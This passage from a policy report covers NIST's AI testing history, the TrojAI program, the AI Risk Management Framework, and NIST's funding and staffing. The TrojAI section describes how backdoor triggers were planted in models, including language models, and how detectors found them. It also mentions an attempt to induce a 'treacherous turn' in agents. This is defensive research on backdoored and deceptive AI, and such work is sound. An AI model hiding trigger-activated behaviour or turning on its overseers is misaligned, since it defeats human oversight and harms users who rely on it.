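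NIST also could not have run a frontier model on the computers it used for face recognition tests, even if a company had handed one over. Its 2018 search test didn't support graphics processors, the chips that usually run large AI models, and the graphics processors in its one-to-one test had only 12 gigabytes of memory each.

The larger difference is that a frontier model has no fixed task, unlike a face or fingerprint matcher. NIST's 2017 plan for testing face matchers, including the full interface, is 15 pages long, and the names attached to millions of photos supplied the correct answers. No government file lists the correct outputs of a frontier model. The face testers were very good at running other people's software securely and counting its errors, but they didn't have to decide what the software was for.

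## Tests in which someone tries to deceive the system

Most of NIST's tests used genuine speech, documents and photographs. In a smaller group, someone had tampered with the material, and a system scored well by detecting the tampering. These tests are the best evidence against the claim that NIST measured only accuracy, a claim NIST itself came close to making in its 2021 plan.

In the Media Forensics Challenge, which NIST ran from 2017 to 2020, software had to judge whether an image or video was authentic. NIST's face recognition testers also studied *morphs*, which are passport photos that blend two people's faces, and *presentation attacks*, which are attempts to fool the camera, for example with a mask or a printed photo. An ordinary face matcher can easily accept a morph because a good morph resembles both people. The detection software in these tests had to flag the fakes without flagging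 too many genuine photos.

NIST also worked on vocabulary and tools. In 2019 it published a draft taxonomy of *adversarial machine learning*, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and of defences against them. An attacker might corrupt the training data, for instance, or craft an input that the trained model misclassifies. NIST wanted the taxonomy to provide common terms for future security standards, and later revisions added attacks on generative models. Dioptra, NIST's open-source software testbed, lets people run such attacks on a model and measure the damage. Neither is an evaluation in NIST's sense, because the taxonomy produces no scores and Dioptra produces them only when someone runs a test.

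TrojAI, the IARPA program on hidden behaviour in AI models, did produce scores, and over several years.

### Building sabotaged models

A *trojan*, or backdoor, is behaviour that someone has hidden in a model. The model works normally until its input contains a *trigger*, such as a coloured shape in a picture or a phrase in a text. IARPA started the program in 2020 for buyers who get a finished model from somebody else, can't inspect its training data, and want to know whether it is safe to use (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report).

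Each test item in TrojAI was an entire trained model, rather than a photo or pair of photos as in a face recognition test. NIST and its test-team partners, including Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, built 19,264 of these models, about half with trojans.

The first rounds used models that classified traffic signs. To plant a trojan, the team altered some training pictures so that the model learned to give a wrong answer when the trigger appeared. Some triggers worked only on one type of sign or in one part of the picture. Others changed the colour of the whole image, which defeated detectors that searched for a small suspicious patch.

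A badly trained model also makes strange mistakes, and a detector might confuse these with a trojan. NIST therefore required its models to reach a minimum accuracy. Another 28,235 models either fell below this minimum or were surplus.

For the June 2020 round, NIST released 1,000 labeled models for teams to develop detectors. It kept another 100 models secret for the leaderboard and 100 more as a holdout set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the leaderboard. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports that several teams also met the target on the holdout set.

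### Scoring a detector

As in the face recognition tests, NIST ran the teams' software on secret data. It posted the results on a public leaderboard (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, 2020). For each model, a detector had to return the probability that the model contained a trojan.

The main score at first was *cross-entropy*. For a single model,

penalty = −ln(probability the detector gave to the correct answer),

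and the score is the average penalty. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. NIST set the target for the early rounds at half that, 0.345, which a detector would reach by giving the right answer a probability of about 71% every time. This is the penalty from the 2006 speaker tests in another form, with a natural logarithm in place of base 2.

Confident mistakes are heavily penalized here too. Giving the correct answer a probability of 0.001 brings a penalty of 6.9. In August 2020 a detector from Indiana University scored 6.19, about nine times as bad as guessing, although it was better than chance at ranking poisoned models above clean ones. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid answers near 0 or 1.

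The program later made *ROC-AUC* its main score, which depends only on how the detector ranks the models. When every poisoned model is paired with every clean one, ROC-AUC is the share of pairs in which the detector gives the poisoned model the higher probability of being poisoned. If a detector gives three poisoned models probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, only the pair with 0.4 and 0.5 is in the wrong order. The score is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

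The change made sense for comparing research methods, but it was less helpful to the buyer, who must accept or reject one model and needs to know what a probability of 0.6 means.

### Results from 2020 to 2024

Purdue University's team entered detectors throughout the program. The table shows some of its results, from Reese and colleagues.

| Round | What the models did | ROC-AUC | Cross-entropy |
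|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classified images | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| February 2021 | Classified images | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| March 2021 | Judged the sentiment of a text | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| September 2021 | Answered questions about a text | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Summer 2022 | Located objects in images | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| February 2023 | Located objects in images | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| April 2024 | Generated text (large language models) | 1.00 | 0.32 |

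The scores are fairly flat, but this doesn't show that detectors stopped improving, because the test team tried to make each round harder. NIST got better evidence by running detectors from three image rounds on models from the other rounds. Many did well only on the round they had entered. A group that included Purdue produced detectors that, with each round, worked better on models from other rounds, though still imperfectly. NIST warned on the leaderboard site that scores applied only to the particular dataset and didn't indicate a detector's general quality.

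Teams could submit about every 12 hours, compared with every four months in the face recognition tests, so they had many more chances to tune their software to the secret models. NIST checked for this in the February 2021 round. In the cases it examined, detectors often did better on the published models than on the secret ones because they had overfitted to the public data. They did not do noticeably better on the leaderboard set than on the holdout set, so they had not overfitted to the leaderboard.

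The even split between clean and poisoned models also makes a detector look more useful than it would be where trojans are rare. Suppose that one in 1,000 models on a download site has a trojan, and that a detector catches 90% of trojans but wrongly flags 10% of clean models. Among 10,000 models, it would catch nine of the ten trojans and raise 999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its warnings would be correct.

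### Language models enter the program

TrojAI had tested text models since March 2021, but each model did a single task, such as classifying sentiment. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* dates the first round with large language models to April 2024. Reese and colleagues explain that this work became possible when Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023, because a detector needs access to a model's parameters.

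The April 2024 round had only 12 secret models, and four teams ranked them perfectly. If six of the 12 had trojans, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of being perfect, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the trojans were easy to detect because each trigger was a fixed phrase that produced a fixed response, and the models had learned the responses so thoroughly that they would often complete one from its first word. Purdue's method exploited this by trying every word in the vocabulary as the possible start of a hidden response and checking whether the model gave unusually high probability to the words that followed.

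NIST had also included a poisoned model in the round only if its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Researchers on the test team later ran the four detectors that had scored perfectly on models with less reliable triggers. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. This is a serious weakness, since an attacker who can try many times doesn't need a trigger that always works.

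For an October 2024 round, NIST made the hidden behaviour less predictable. A poisoned model might answer a question correctly and then advertise an invented product, in wording tailored to the question.

That autumn teams also tried to remove trojans from language models. NIST scored them on *fidelity*:

fidelity = (share of attacks that no longer work) × (general ability after repair / general ability before).

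If a repair cuts a trigger's success rate from 90% to 30%, it stops two thirds of the attacks that used to work. If the model's score on a broad multiple-choice exam also falls from 0.60 to 0.57, the model keeps 95% of its score, and fidelity is 0.67 × 0.95, or about 0.63. For a clean model, fidelity is just the share of the exam score it keeps. The best entry on the leaderboard in the final report averaged 0.52, not far above the 0.45 for the example software that NIST gave entrants. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem.

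They also conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and the newer triggers are too subtle. The four perfect scores despite these problems are mostly explained by easy triggers. The largest models in the program had about 9 billion parameters. The program did not cover larger frontier models, reasoning models or AI agents, which act on a computer with little supervision.

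### A threat set in advance and one still to find

In TrojAI, NIST and its partners played the adversary. They chose the triggers, planted them and recorded which models had them. NIST still measured accuracy, in this case how well a detector could tell poisoned models from clean ones. The claim that NIST measured only accuracy therefore understates the range of subjects it took on, but is mostly right about the measurements.

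A test of what a general-purpose model could do for an attacker has to start earlier, because nobody has planted anything for the tester to find. The tester must first work out what kinds of help would matter and then try to get the model to provide them, without a complete answer key. If a detector overlooked ten of 100 poisoned models, NIST could count the misses and the developers could study them, but testers who overlook a model's ability to help with a new kind of attack can't discover the omission from their results.

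TrojAI did involve a search for unknown threats, since the detectors weren't given the triggers, but Purdue and the other research teams did the searching, while NIST graded it. NIST's methods also suit hacking exercises for frontier models well, because those exercises have known solutions, but having a solution to each exercise doesn't help a tester decide which exercises to set.

NIST's answer key labeled a model "clean" if the test team had not planted a trojan in it. But some clean models had learned misleading shortcuts from their training data, such as linking cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit much like a trigger. Flagging such a model counted as a false alarm, even if the detector had found a real weakness. The test team later looked for these "natural trojans" in image and language models, which was the closest its work came to finding a threat that nobody had set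 in advance.

Mazeika (2023) describes a contest outside NIST that let entrants design more of the attack. One track invited them to make trojans that were hard to detect, and the winning method became the attack used in the final round. The paper's keywords include "ML Safety", which suggests that some safety researchers regarded trojan detection as part of their field.

### Skills close to frontier testing

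The most useful skill was building the poisoned models. NIST made 209 language models for the April 2024 round by fine-tuning an existing one, and used 24 of them. Preparing them probably took several months, so some NIST staff were likely working directly with language models around the time the institute opened in November 2023.

The same skill could help with elicitation. A tester could train a model to hide an ability until a prompt contains a trigger, then see whether colleagues who don't know the trigger can bring the ability out. They could then check their elicitation methods against a known ability, which they normally can't do in frontier testing. The TrojAI test team did related work with small agents in simulated worlds. It tried, with mixed results, to produce a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well until its overseers can no longer stop it.

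NIST also knew how to run other people's code safely. In TrojAI, each detector ran without a network connection in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. Frontier testers need similar isolation when a model writes and runs attack code, and the institute later tested how easily attackers could hijack AI agents. The danger in TrojAI was milder. NIST called the submissions "somewhat untrusted" and required every team to name a contact at its institution to call if something looked wrong.

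Working on TrojAI for IARPA gave NIST practice in turning an intelligence agency's concern into a test with rules and scores. The work is weaker evidence that NIST staff could have handled secret threats, because TrojAI published training data for every round and opened its leaderboard to outside teams.

Reese and colleagues list 11 NIST staff on the test team. Their work required machine learning, statistics and secure computing, which a frontier testing team also needs. It did not require hacking or virology.

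## The AI Risk Management Framework and the 2021 measurement plan

In the years before the institute opened, NIST staff wrote two documents on how people should assess AI systems. The draft measurement plan of June 2021 described the tests NIST had run and those it hoped to add. Version 1.0 of the AI RMF, from January 2023, contains advice on how an organisation should arrange its own work on AI risk, but no test data, scores or pass marks. Both documents record which dangers NIST's staff had in mind shortly before the government needed someone to test frontier models.

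### What NIST could measure in 2021

NIST developed the plan after seeing organisations deploy AI systems at some expense and then abandon them because of problems in properties that nobody had measured properly. High accuracy doesn't rule out such problems, so NIST also wanted to measure bias, explainability, privacy, security and safety, though its progress was uneven.

| Property | What NIST had by June 2021 |
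|---|---|
| Bias | Measurements in face recognition and search |
| Security | TrojAI, a draft taxonomy of attacks, testbed software |
| Privacy | A contest on removing personal details from data sets |
| Explainability | Draft principles and "nascent efforts" at measurement |
| Safety | Research on possible methods, some from healthcare and insurance |

The last row matters most for frontier models. NIST noted that people use "safety" in many senses, and gave one example that divides it into specification, robustness and assurance. Roughly, these terms cover whether the designers gave the system the right goal, whether it copes with unusual conditions, and whether people can monitor and control it. All three mainly concern a system that fails to do what its designers wanted. A model that gives a malicious user correct advice on growing a virus may have no such fault, and the plan had no category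 for that danger.

NIST also didn't believe that one metric or method could measure all of AI, which is sensible, since no single score would be useful for both a translation system and a fingerprint matcher. It expected never to reach every application individually, "even with great labor", so it planned to concentrate on those that most needed measurement. The plan didn't specify which applications those were, a choice that is much harder with a general-purpose model.

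One research project in the plan, on *active evaluation*, would suit frontier testing well. In this method, a tester runs a system on a large set of unmarked items, then chooses which outputs to have marked to get a precise score from as few marks as possible. If a model has answered 10,000 biology questions and a virologist has time to mark 300, the choice of those 300 strongly affects how precise the score is. For this project, NIST assumed that the marker is always right, which is risky when the outputs are advice on laboratory work.

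### What became of the plan

The most ambitious proposal was the AI Trustworthiness Conference (TRUC), modelled on TREC. Teams would have used common data and metrics to work on properties such as bias and security, and met at a workshop at the end of each cycle. NIST also planned talks every two weeks and a handbook of case studies.

The talks did take place. In *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, Tabassi (2023), who led NIST's work on trustworthy AI, told Congress that October that NIST was hosting them. There is no known record of a TRUC meeting or a finished handbook. More than two years after the plan, Tabassi still described community evaluations of trustworthiness as something NIST was "looking to" do.

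In October 2023, ITL had no ongoing test of trustworthiness in general that it could have extended to chatbots. Work on the framework may be part of the reason, since NIST began it within weeks of the 2021 workshop and Tabassi described the agency's resources as limited.

### How NIST wrote the framework

Congress had ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST drafted it in public:

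- **Summer 2021:** NIST asks for information, and organisations reply by September.
- **December 2021:** It publishes a concept paper.
- **March 2022:** It publishes the initial draft and holds a second workshop.
- **August 2022:** It publishes the second draft, along with a draft Playbook of suggested actions. ExecutiveGov reported that comments were due by 29 September and that another workshop would begin on 18 October.
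- **26 January 2023:** It releases version 1.0.

The process took 18 months and more than 240 organisations contributed, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a page in its online resource center. Several of these organisations were mainly concerned with catastrophe. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute wrote to NIST, as did the Future of Life Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, and a team at the University of California, Berkeley. Anthony Barrett of the Berkeley team also posted on a forum for effective altruists, offering to discuss comments with anyone else preparing them on AI safety.

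### Four functions and seven characteristics

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. GOVERN covers policies and responsibilities. MAP covers what the system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. MEASURE covers assessing the mapped risks, and MANAGE covers deciding what to do about them, including whether to go ahead.

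The functions break down into 72 subcategories, each a sentence or more describing something an organisation should have in place. Organisations may use as many or as few as they like.

NIST also listed seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, which ITL staff later used in ARIA. The system should be valid and reliable, meaning that it does its intended job consistently. It should also be safe, withstand attacks and mishaps, and protect privacy. People should be able to find out about the system and hold someone responsible for it, and they should be able to understand its output. Its makers should limit harmful bias. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the rest, because people shouldn't trust a system that doesn't work, even if it is transparent.

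### Applying MEASURE to a chatbot

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines. Under MAP, the company writes down who will use the chatbot and what harm it might do, such as telling someone that two drugs are safe together when they aren't. The company also sets its *risk tolerance*, the amount of risk it is willing to accept.

Under MEASURE, the company chooses metrics for these risks, starting with the most significant, and records any risks it won't measure. It documents its test questions and tests the chatbot in conditions similar to real use. It also has to show that the chatbot is safe and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance".

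The company's pharmacists write 500 questions, mark the chatbot's answers and find two that are dangerous, a rate of 0.4%. The chatbot passes if the company set a tolerance of 1% and fails if it set one of 0.1%. NIST doesn't prescribe the tolerance, supply the questions or define a dangerous answer.

A rival company might write 50 easy questions, find no dangerous answers and declare its chatbot safe. By the rule of three, the chatbot's true rate of dangerous answers on questions like those could be as high as 6%. NIST calls for measures of uncertainty, so a careful company would notice the problem, but the framework is voluntary and NIST doesn't check the results. Even two careful companies would produce scores that can't be compared, because they would have used different questions and graders, which is the problem NIST's shared tasks existed to prevent.

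NIST deliberately left these choices open because it wanted guidance that any organisation could use with any AI technology, and a hospital and a film recommendation service shouldn't have the same tolerance for error. That is a good reason to leave them open in general advice, but someone who knew all 72 subcategories would still have to design the test.

The AI Risk Management Framework shows that NIST's staff understood why that is hard. It warns that experts don't agree on reliable measures of risk, that people can game or oversimplify a measure, that laboratory results may differ from what happens in real use, and that ground truth may be unavailable or may not exist. It lists construct validation among the things to document, which fills a gap in the 2021 glossary. It also says that a system meant to replace or assist people needs a human baseline for comparison. An uplift study rests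 on similar reasoning, although NIST had ordinary work in mind rather than attacks.

### General-purpose models, catastrophe and red-teaming

Version 1.0 came out less than two months after ChatGPT and mentions large language models only once, as a possible subject for a later *profile*, NIST's term for a version of the framework adapted to a particular use or technology. The phrase "general-purpose" doesn't appear. NIST lists generative AI among the problems that earlier guidance couldn't handle, but gives no specific advice on it. The most relevant line is in an appendix, where NIST notes that the failures of large pre-trained models are harder to predict because of the models' emergent properties. These are abilities or behaviours that nobody designed and that may appear as models grow.

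The framework has one sentence on catastrophic risk. NIST advises that when a system presents unacceptable risk, such as when severe harms are occurring or "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop until people can manage the risks. NIST didn't explain how a developer would know that such risks were present, which is what dangerous capability tests are meant to determine.

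The framework doesn't mention *red-teaming*, in which people attack or provoke a system to find its weaknesses. NIST did recommend using independent assessors and evaluating the system's security. A company could include red-teaming under either recommendation, but it could also skip red-teaming and still claim to have followed the framework.

### What outside commenters asked for

NIST wrote little about catastrophic risk despite receiving advice on it. In 2021 Jared Brown of the Future of Life Institute told NIST that one of the greatest challenges was to evaluate effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact". The same year UC Berkeley sent NIST a description of global catastrophic risks from AI and urged the agency to stay in close contact with AI safety researchers.

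A passage in NIST's concept paper that December was worded so much like Brown's that NIST almost certainly took it from him. The concept paper referred to "costly outcomes or catastrophic risks", where Brown had written "catastrophic or even existential risks". It also mentioned the need to ensure "the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems", meaning that they should behave as people intend.

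NIST dropped the passage from the initial draft in March 2022. In *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) asked NIST to restore it. They argued that models such as GPT-3 could be used in many sectors, so a single flaw might cause failures in all of them at once. They also pointed out that NIST's guide to security risks already had a rating for a "catastrophic adverse effect".

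GovAI's *Submission to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* likewise called for more emphasis on unlikely but very harmful events. The Future of Life Institute asked NIST to address catastrophic risks and general-purpose systems. NIST added the sentence about stopping development, or one very close to it, in the second draft. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) urged NIST to keep that sentence.

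Version 1.0 shows which other requests NIST accepted.

| Request | Made by | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Test safety before deployment, not after | UC Berkeley | Accepted, with a change from "deployed product" to a system "to be deployed" |
| Mention abuse and misuse under security | UC Berkeley | Accepted, in four added words |
| Make misuse a characteristic of its own | GovAI | Not accepted |
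| List cases of misuse when mapping risks | UC Berkeley | No subcategory names misuse |
| Add alignment as a guiding principle | GovAI | Not accepted |
| Prepare users for general-purpose models | Barrett and colleagues | Large pre-trained models mentioned in passing |

NIST was fairly willing to change the framework's wording but much less willing to change its structure. This is understandable, since more than 240 organisations helped to shape the document and most of its readers would never train a frontier model. The commenters weren't bitter about it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement Regarding the Release of NIST’s AI RMF* (2023) praised the framework as "a global public good".

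Some of them wrote the missing parts themselves. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) gives advice on catastrophic risks to accompany the framework. In November 2023 the Berkeley center published a full profile for general-purpose AI, after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors, according to UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST Request for Information*.

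This history is better evidence about NIST's priorities than about its staff's abilities. The staff had heard about misuse and catastrophic risk by September 2021, long before anyone proposed an institute. But much of the detailed thinking on these risks reached them in letters from outside NIST, some of them from the AI safety community, from which the institute would later recruit.

### The Generative AI Profile

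In June 2023 NIST set up a public working group of volunteers, led by NIST staff, to help write a profile for generative AI. Tabassi reported that about 1,000 people had joined by October. The group worked on testing models before release, tracing the origin of digital content, reporting incidents, and governance. President Biden's executive order that autumn called for a generative AI companion to the framework.

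The draft still left out misalignment, in which a system's goals or actions depart from what people intend. Safety researchers considered this risk central. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on the problem, asked for a separate misalignment category in its *Comments on NIST AI RMF* (2024).

NIST released the final profile, AI 600-1, on 26 July 2024, 18 months after version 1.0. It includes the risk that a model might give people information about weapons, a threat of the kind the institute was created to test for. Hundreds of outsiders had taken part, and the institute had existed for eight months, so ITL's evaluation staff were not solely responsible for this guidance.

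The profile also took 13 months from the launch of the working group. That pace is reasonable for guidance, but a company may finish and release a model in less time. If ITL had used the same consensus process to test frontier models, many of its results would have arrived after the models were released.

### The revision since 2025

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed NIST to revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Of these, version 1.0 mentions only diversity, equity and inclusion by name, mainly in a category on the make-up of the workforce. The framework also has a subcategory on the environmental impact of training models, which NIST may decide the instruction also covers.

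None of this requires NIST to say more about dangerous capabilities or how to measure them. NIST still listed the revised framework as future work in March 2026, and by August its resource center described the revision as "in progress". Meanwhile, NIST has kept adding to the old version. In April 2026 it published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, according to the project's main page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

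### The TEVV-Athlon draft

On 7 August 2026 NIST published a draft that comes closer to instructions for organisations on how to run a test. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), numbered AI 200-2, presents a four-stage method for designing an assessment. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, NIST's umbrella term for checking AI systems. The draft was open for comment until 6 October.

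An organisation decides what it wants to find out, then builds a "TEVV-Athlon", a set of events and tools that produce data about the system. NIST groups the data into "blocks", each related to a concept the organisation wants to measure. For the pharmacy chatbot, one event might be an afternoon in which pharmacists question it, and one block might hold the data on dangerous advice. The method is meant to work for language models and AI agents as well as older statistical systems.

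*NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute, which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, contrasts the draft framework's approach with one-size-fits-all tests. NIST had already written in 2021 that no single measure could cover all of AI, and the draft turns that position into a procedure.

The procedure should help the pharmacy more than the framework did, because the company would have a worked example to follow. It would help less with a frontier model, because the method is built around an organisation's own objectives, and a developer's objectives may not include finding out whether its model could help someone make a weapon. A government tester could adopt the method with that objective, but would still need to find biologists, write the tasks and decide which results should cause alarm.

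## Money, staff and legal authority

Besides skill, a testing program needs money to pay testers, authority to hire them, and a reason to work on one subject before another. For much of NIST's AI testing, other agencies provided the money and the reason.

### Sponsors and their subjects

DARPA and IARPA paid for most of NIST's speech, translation and video tests. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security paid for much of its face testing. The sponsors' needs determined what NIST tested, so it tested translation from Arabic and Chinese for DARPA and trojan detectors for IARPA.

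NIST staff therefore had more say over how to measure something than over what to measure. A manager who thought in 2022 that chatbots were more urgent than trojans couldn't simply spend IARPA's money on chatbots.

It is hard to tell how much of the AI work depended on sponsors. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2021 Budget Submission to Congress* (2020) shows no reimbursable work under the main laboratory appropriation. NIST accounts for such work in a separate working capital fund, which had 686 of the agency's 3,487 positions in 2020. The fund also covers calibrations and other paid services, so its size doesn't show the share for AI.

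Sponsorship makes ITL's abilities harder to judge. Before 2023, NIST had no test of whether a language model could help someone make a weapon, but no sponsor is known to have asked for one. If Homeland Security had offered money and a team of biologists, ITL's evaluation staff could probably have designed the sampling and scoring, much as they did for IARPA, but they would have depended on the sponsor for the biology.

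### What NIST asked for and what it got

NIST also had AI money of its own from Congress, though less than it wanted. The table shows the increases it requested. (A US fiscal year begins in the previous October, so fiscal 2024 began a month before the institute opened.)

| Fiscal year | Increase requested for AI | New positions requested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $25 million | 24, including a few for other technologies | $6.5 million |
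| 2023 | $15 million | 16 | Little or no increase |
| 2024 | $5 million | About 11 | 10% cut to NIST as a whole |
| 2025 | $47.7 million | 44 | NIST as a whole got $1.157 billion, having asked for nearly $1.5 billion |

NIST's *FY 2021 Budget Review* (2021) reports the 2021 outcome and lists the risk management framework among the things the $6.5 million would pay for. The 2025 request is in NIST (2024). For 2022, NIST (2021) requested a 44.7% increase in the whole agency's budget, with AI as one of several priorities, and Congress granted only part of the AI request.

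NIST's 2021 budget request also started from a small base of 15 positions and $23.9 million, which covered AI and a few related technologies. AI Business' *Google-backed Anthropic Calls for More Public Funding for AI Standards* puts the AI budget for 2020 at $20 million. With the increase, NIST probably had between $26 million and $31 million for AI in 2021, spread over several laboratories.

No public count of the people who ran NIST's AI tests has been found. In 2023, Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, reviewed NIST's budget submissions and found that the last fully met staffing request, for fiscal 2020, added 12 positions. Its figures imply about 22 positions in AI programs by 2023, which it called approximate because NIST sometimes combined AI with other programs. The count also leaves out people whose salaries sponsors paid. TrojAI's final report alone lists 11 NIST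 staff.

More money might not have changed what those people did. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2023 Budget Submission to Congress* (2022) lists 16 jobs that the extra $15 million would have created. Ten were for specialists in using AI in manufacturing, industrial controls, materials, communications and infrastructure. About four were for computer scientists, a statistician and a mathematician, and two for support staff. None was for a security researcher who could attack software or a biologist who could judge advice on viruses.

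NIST would have given out half of the $15 million it requested as grants and spent only about $1.4 million on salaries in the first year. It also planned a consortium with testbeds for regular benchmarking of AI systems, an idea it took from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The consortium could eventually have tested language models. But NIST wrote the request in early 2022 mainly to help industry use AI, so Congress's failure to fund it explains only a little of why NIST had no tests for dangerous capabilities in 2023.

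In May 2023, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said that the 2024 budget would expand "benchmarking and evaluation of AI systems", according to Nextgov's *Setting Emerging Tech’s Standards Dominates NIST’s 2024 Goals* (2023). She also planned to apply the risk framework to systems like ChatGPT.

Congress cut NIST's budget. Taylor (2024) reports that NIST froze hiring, took on fewer students and postdoctoral researchers, and reduced some programs. Locascio told the House Science Committee, "We can do more with more" (Nextgov, *NIST's emerging tech work will be 'very difficult' without sustained funding*, 2024). An ITL team without a protected budget would have been trying to recruit for frontier testing during the hiring freeze.

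### Expertise, pay and facilities

The National Academies, which advise the government on science, review NIST's laboratories regularly. According to the National Academies, NIST's director asked a panel of 24 volunteers for the 2021 review to judge three ITL divisions on their programs, expertise, facilities, equipment and staffing. These included the Information Access Division, where most of the AI testers worked.

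The National Academies' *An Assessment of Selected Divisions of the Information Technology Laboratory* (2021) praises the group that ran TREC for its "well-chosen new evaluation foci", such as health misinformation and fair ranking. It also notes that one organiser had become a fellow of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing. This is good evidence that NIST had leading experts in testing search engines and that they could take up new subjects, though both new subjects were still about the quality of search results.

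NIST's pay made it difficult to hire some of the people it would have needed to test frontier models. Its 2023 request budgeted $125,838 a year for a senior computer scientist and $89,552 for one a grade lower. The most senior data specialists in the 2021 request would have earned $142,701. Leading AI companies paid far more to people who could have tested frontier models. A university biologist might have found NIST's salary acceptable, so low pay was probably a bigger obstacle to hiring some kinds of experts than others.

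The National Academies' 2024 review also found a clear rise in ITL's labour costs since fiscal 2018. When costs rise faster than appropriations, a laboratory can afford fewer people or has to find outside money, which gives sponsors more influence over its work.

Buildings were a problem for NIST as a whole. In fiscal 2021, Congress cut the agency's construction budget from $118 million to $80 million and ordered an independent study of which buildings most needed repair. The condition of the buildings matters more for calibrating instruments than for testing a language model on its developer's servers, although classified work would need secure rooms.

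Computing power may have been a tighter limit. The 2023 budget request included only about $800,000 of additional equipment for the AI program. That would buy some servers with graphics processors, but running a large model thousands of times, with access to tools and a long time for each attempt, can be expensive even when the developer supplies the hardware.

### Anthropic's proposal of April 2023

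Seven months before the institute opened, Anthropic urged Congress to expand NIST's existing AI work. *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), its memo, asked for $15 million and 22 positions above the fiscal 2023 level, including the $5 million and roughly 11 positions NIST had already requested. Anthropic estimated that the increase would double NIST's AI staff.

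Anthropic cited the face recognition tests, the AI Risk Management Framework and NIST's guidance on bias as the foundation. The accompanying post, *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), also cites MNIST, a set of handwritten digits drawn from NIST databases and used since the 1990s to develop image recognition.

Anthropic mainly proposed that NIST run a voluntary test centre for language models, similar to its face recognition test. Developers would use it to catch risks before release and to compare their models with the best available. Anthropic also wanted NIST to catalogue existing evaluations, check whether they were scientifically valid, and design new ones where they fell short. Checking validity suited ITL best, since its staff had spent decades finding out how metrics such as BLEU could mislead.

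In an interview for VentureBeat's *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark promoted more funding for NIST as a step that "doesn't require anything too wild". Others were then proposing new regulators or a pause in AI development. Anthropic presented the funding as something Congress could do immediately, but not as a substitute for regulation.

The proposal is useful evidence because Anthropic builds frontier models and knew how hard they were to test. But Anthropic also had an interest in the answer, since a voluntary test run by an agency without enforcement powers would cost a developer much less than a licensing system. The proposal shows that a well-informed company thought NIST was the right place to build a testing team, though not that it considered the existing team sufficient, since it wanted to double the staff.

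The memo doesn't specify what the team would have tested. It refers to risks and harmful behaviours in general and doesn't mention hacking or biological weapons. The comparison with face recognition also omits that frontier model testing has no fixed task or answer key.

Safety advocates also supported more money for NIST. Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said that NIST's funding numbers "pale in comparison to the responsibilities" it had received, according to Government Executive's *Can NIST get it all done?* (2024). In January 2024, four senators asked for an additional $10 million to help launch the institute.

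In December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about research awards it planned to make through its AI Safety Institute. They were concerned that NIST might choose recipients without open competition, and they criticised the scientific quality of some AI safety research. NIST responded that it was considering a competitive process and had not yet decided on any awards.

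The committee's complaint was about grants, so it doesn't settle whether NIST should have recruited staff from the same field. But it suggests that the existing staff could offer a useful check, since they came from an organisation with established review procedures and many had spent their careers checking other people's claims. A new institute that relied on a small research community would need that check more than most.

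### What the law allowed

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to develop the risk framework and gave it a general role in AI measurement and voluntary standards. NIST could not require companies to submit models for testing, but companies could volunteer them, as face recognition vendors had done for years.

CAISI now gets access to models and data through memoranda with developers and cooperative research agreements, a kind of contract that federal laboratories have used since the 1980s. ITL could have sought similar arrangements in 2022. Developers might not have agreed, because they had little reason to share an unreleased model with an office that had no instructions to test it and no staff who specialised in its dangers.

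In an executive order of 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities that could cause harm, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The order also required developers of certain powerful models to report the results of their own safety tests to the government, but it did not require them to give NIST the models.

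The order assigned this work to NIST and didn't mention an AI Safety Institute, so the government could have given all of it to ITL without amending the order. ITL would have had the same legal authority as a new body, but the Commerce Department chose to set up a separate one for reasons of organisation and recruitment.

The arrangement was also easy to undo. President Trump rescinded the order soon after he returned to office in January 2025. The institute survived (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*), but it had no statute of its own to protect it.

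### Cuts and appropriations since 2025

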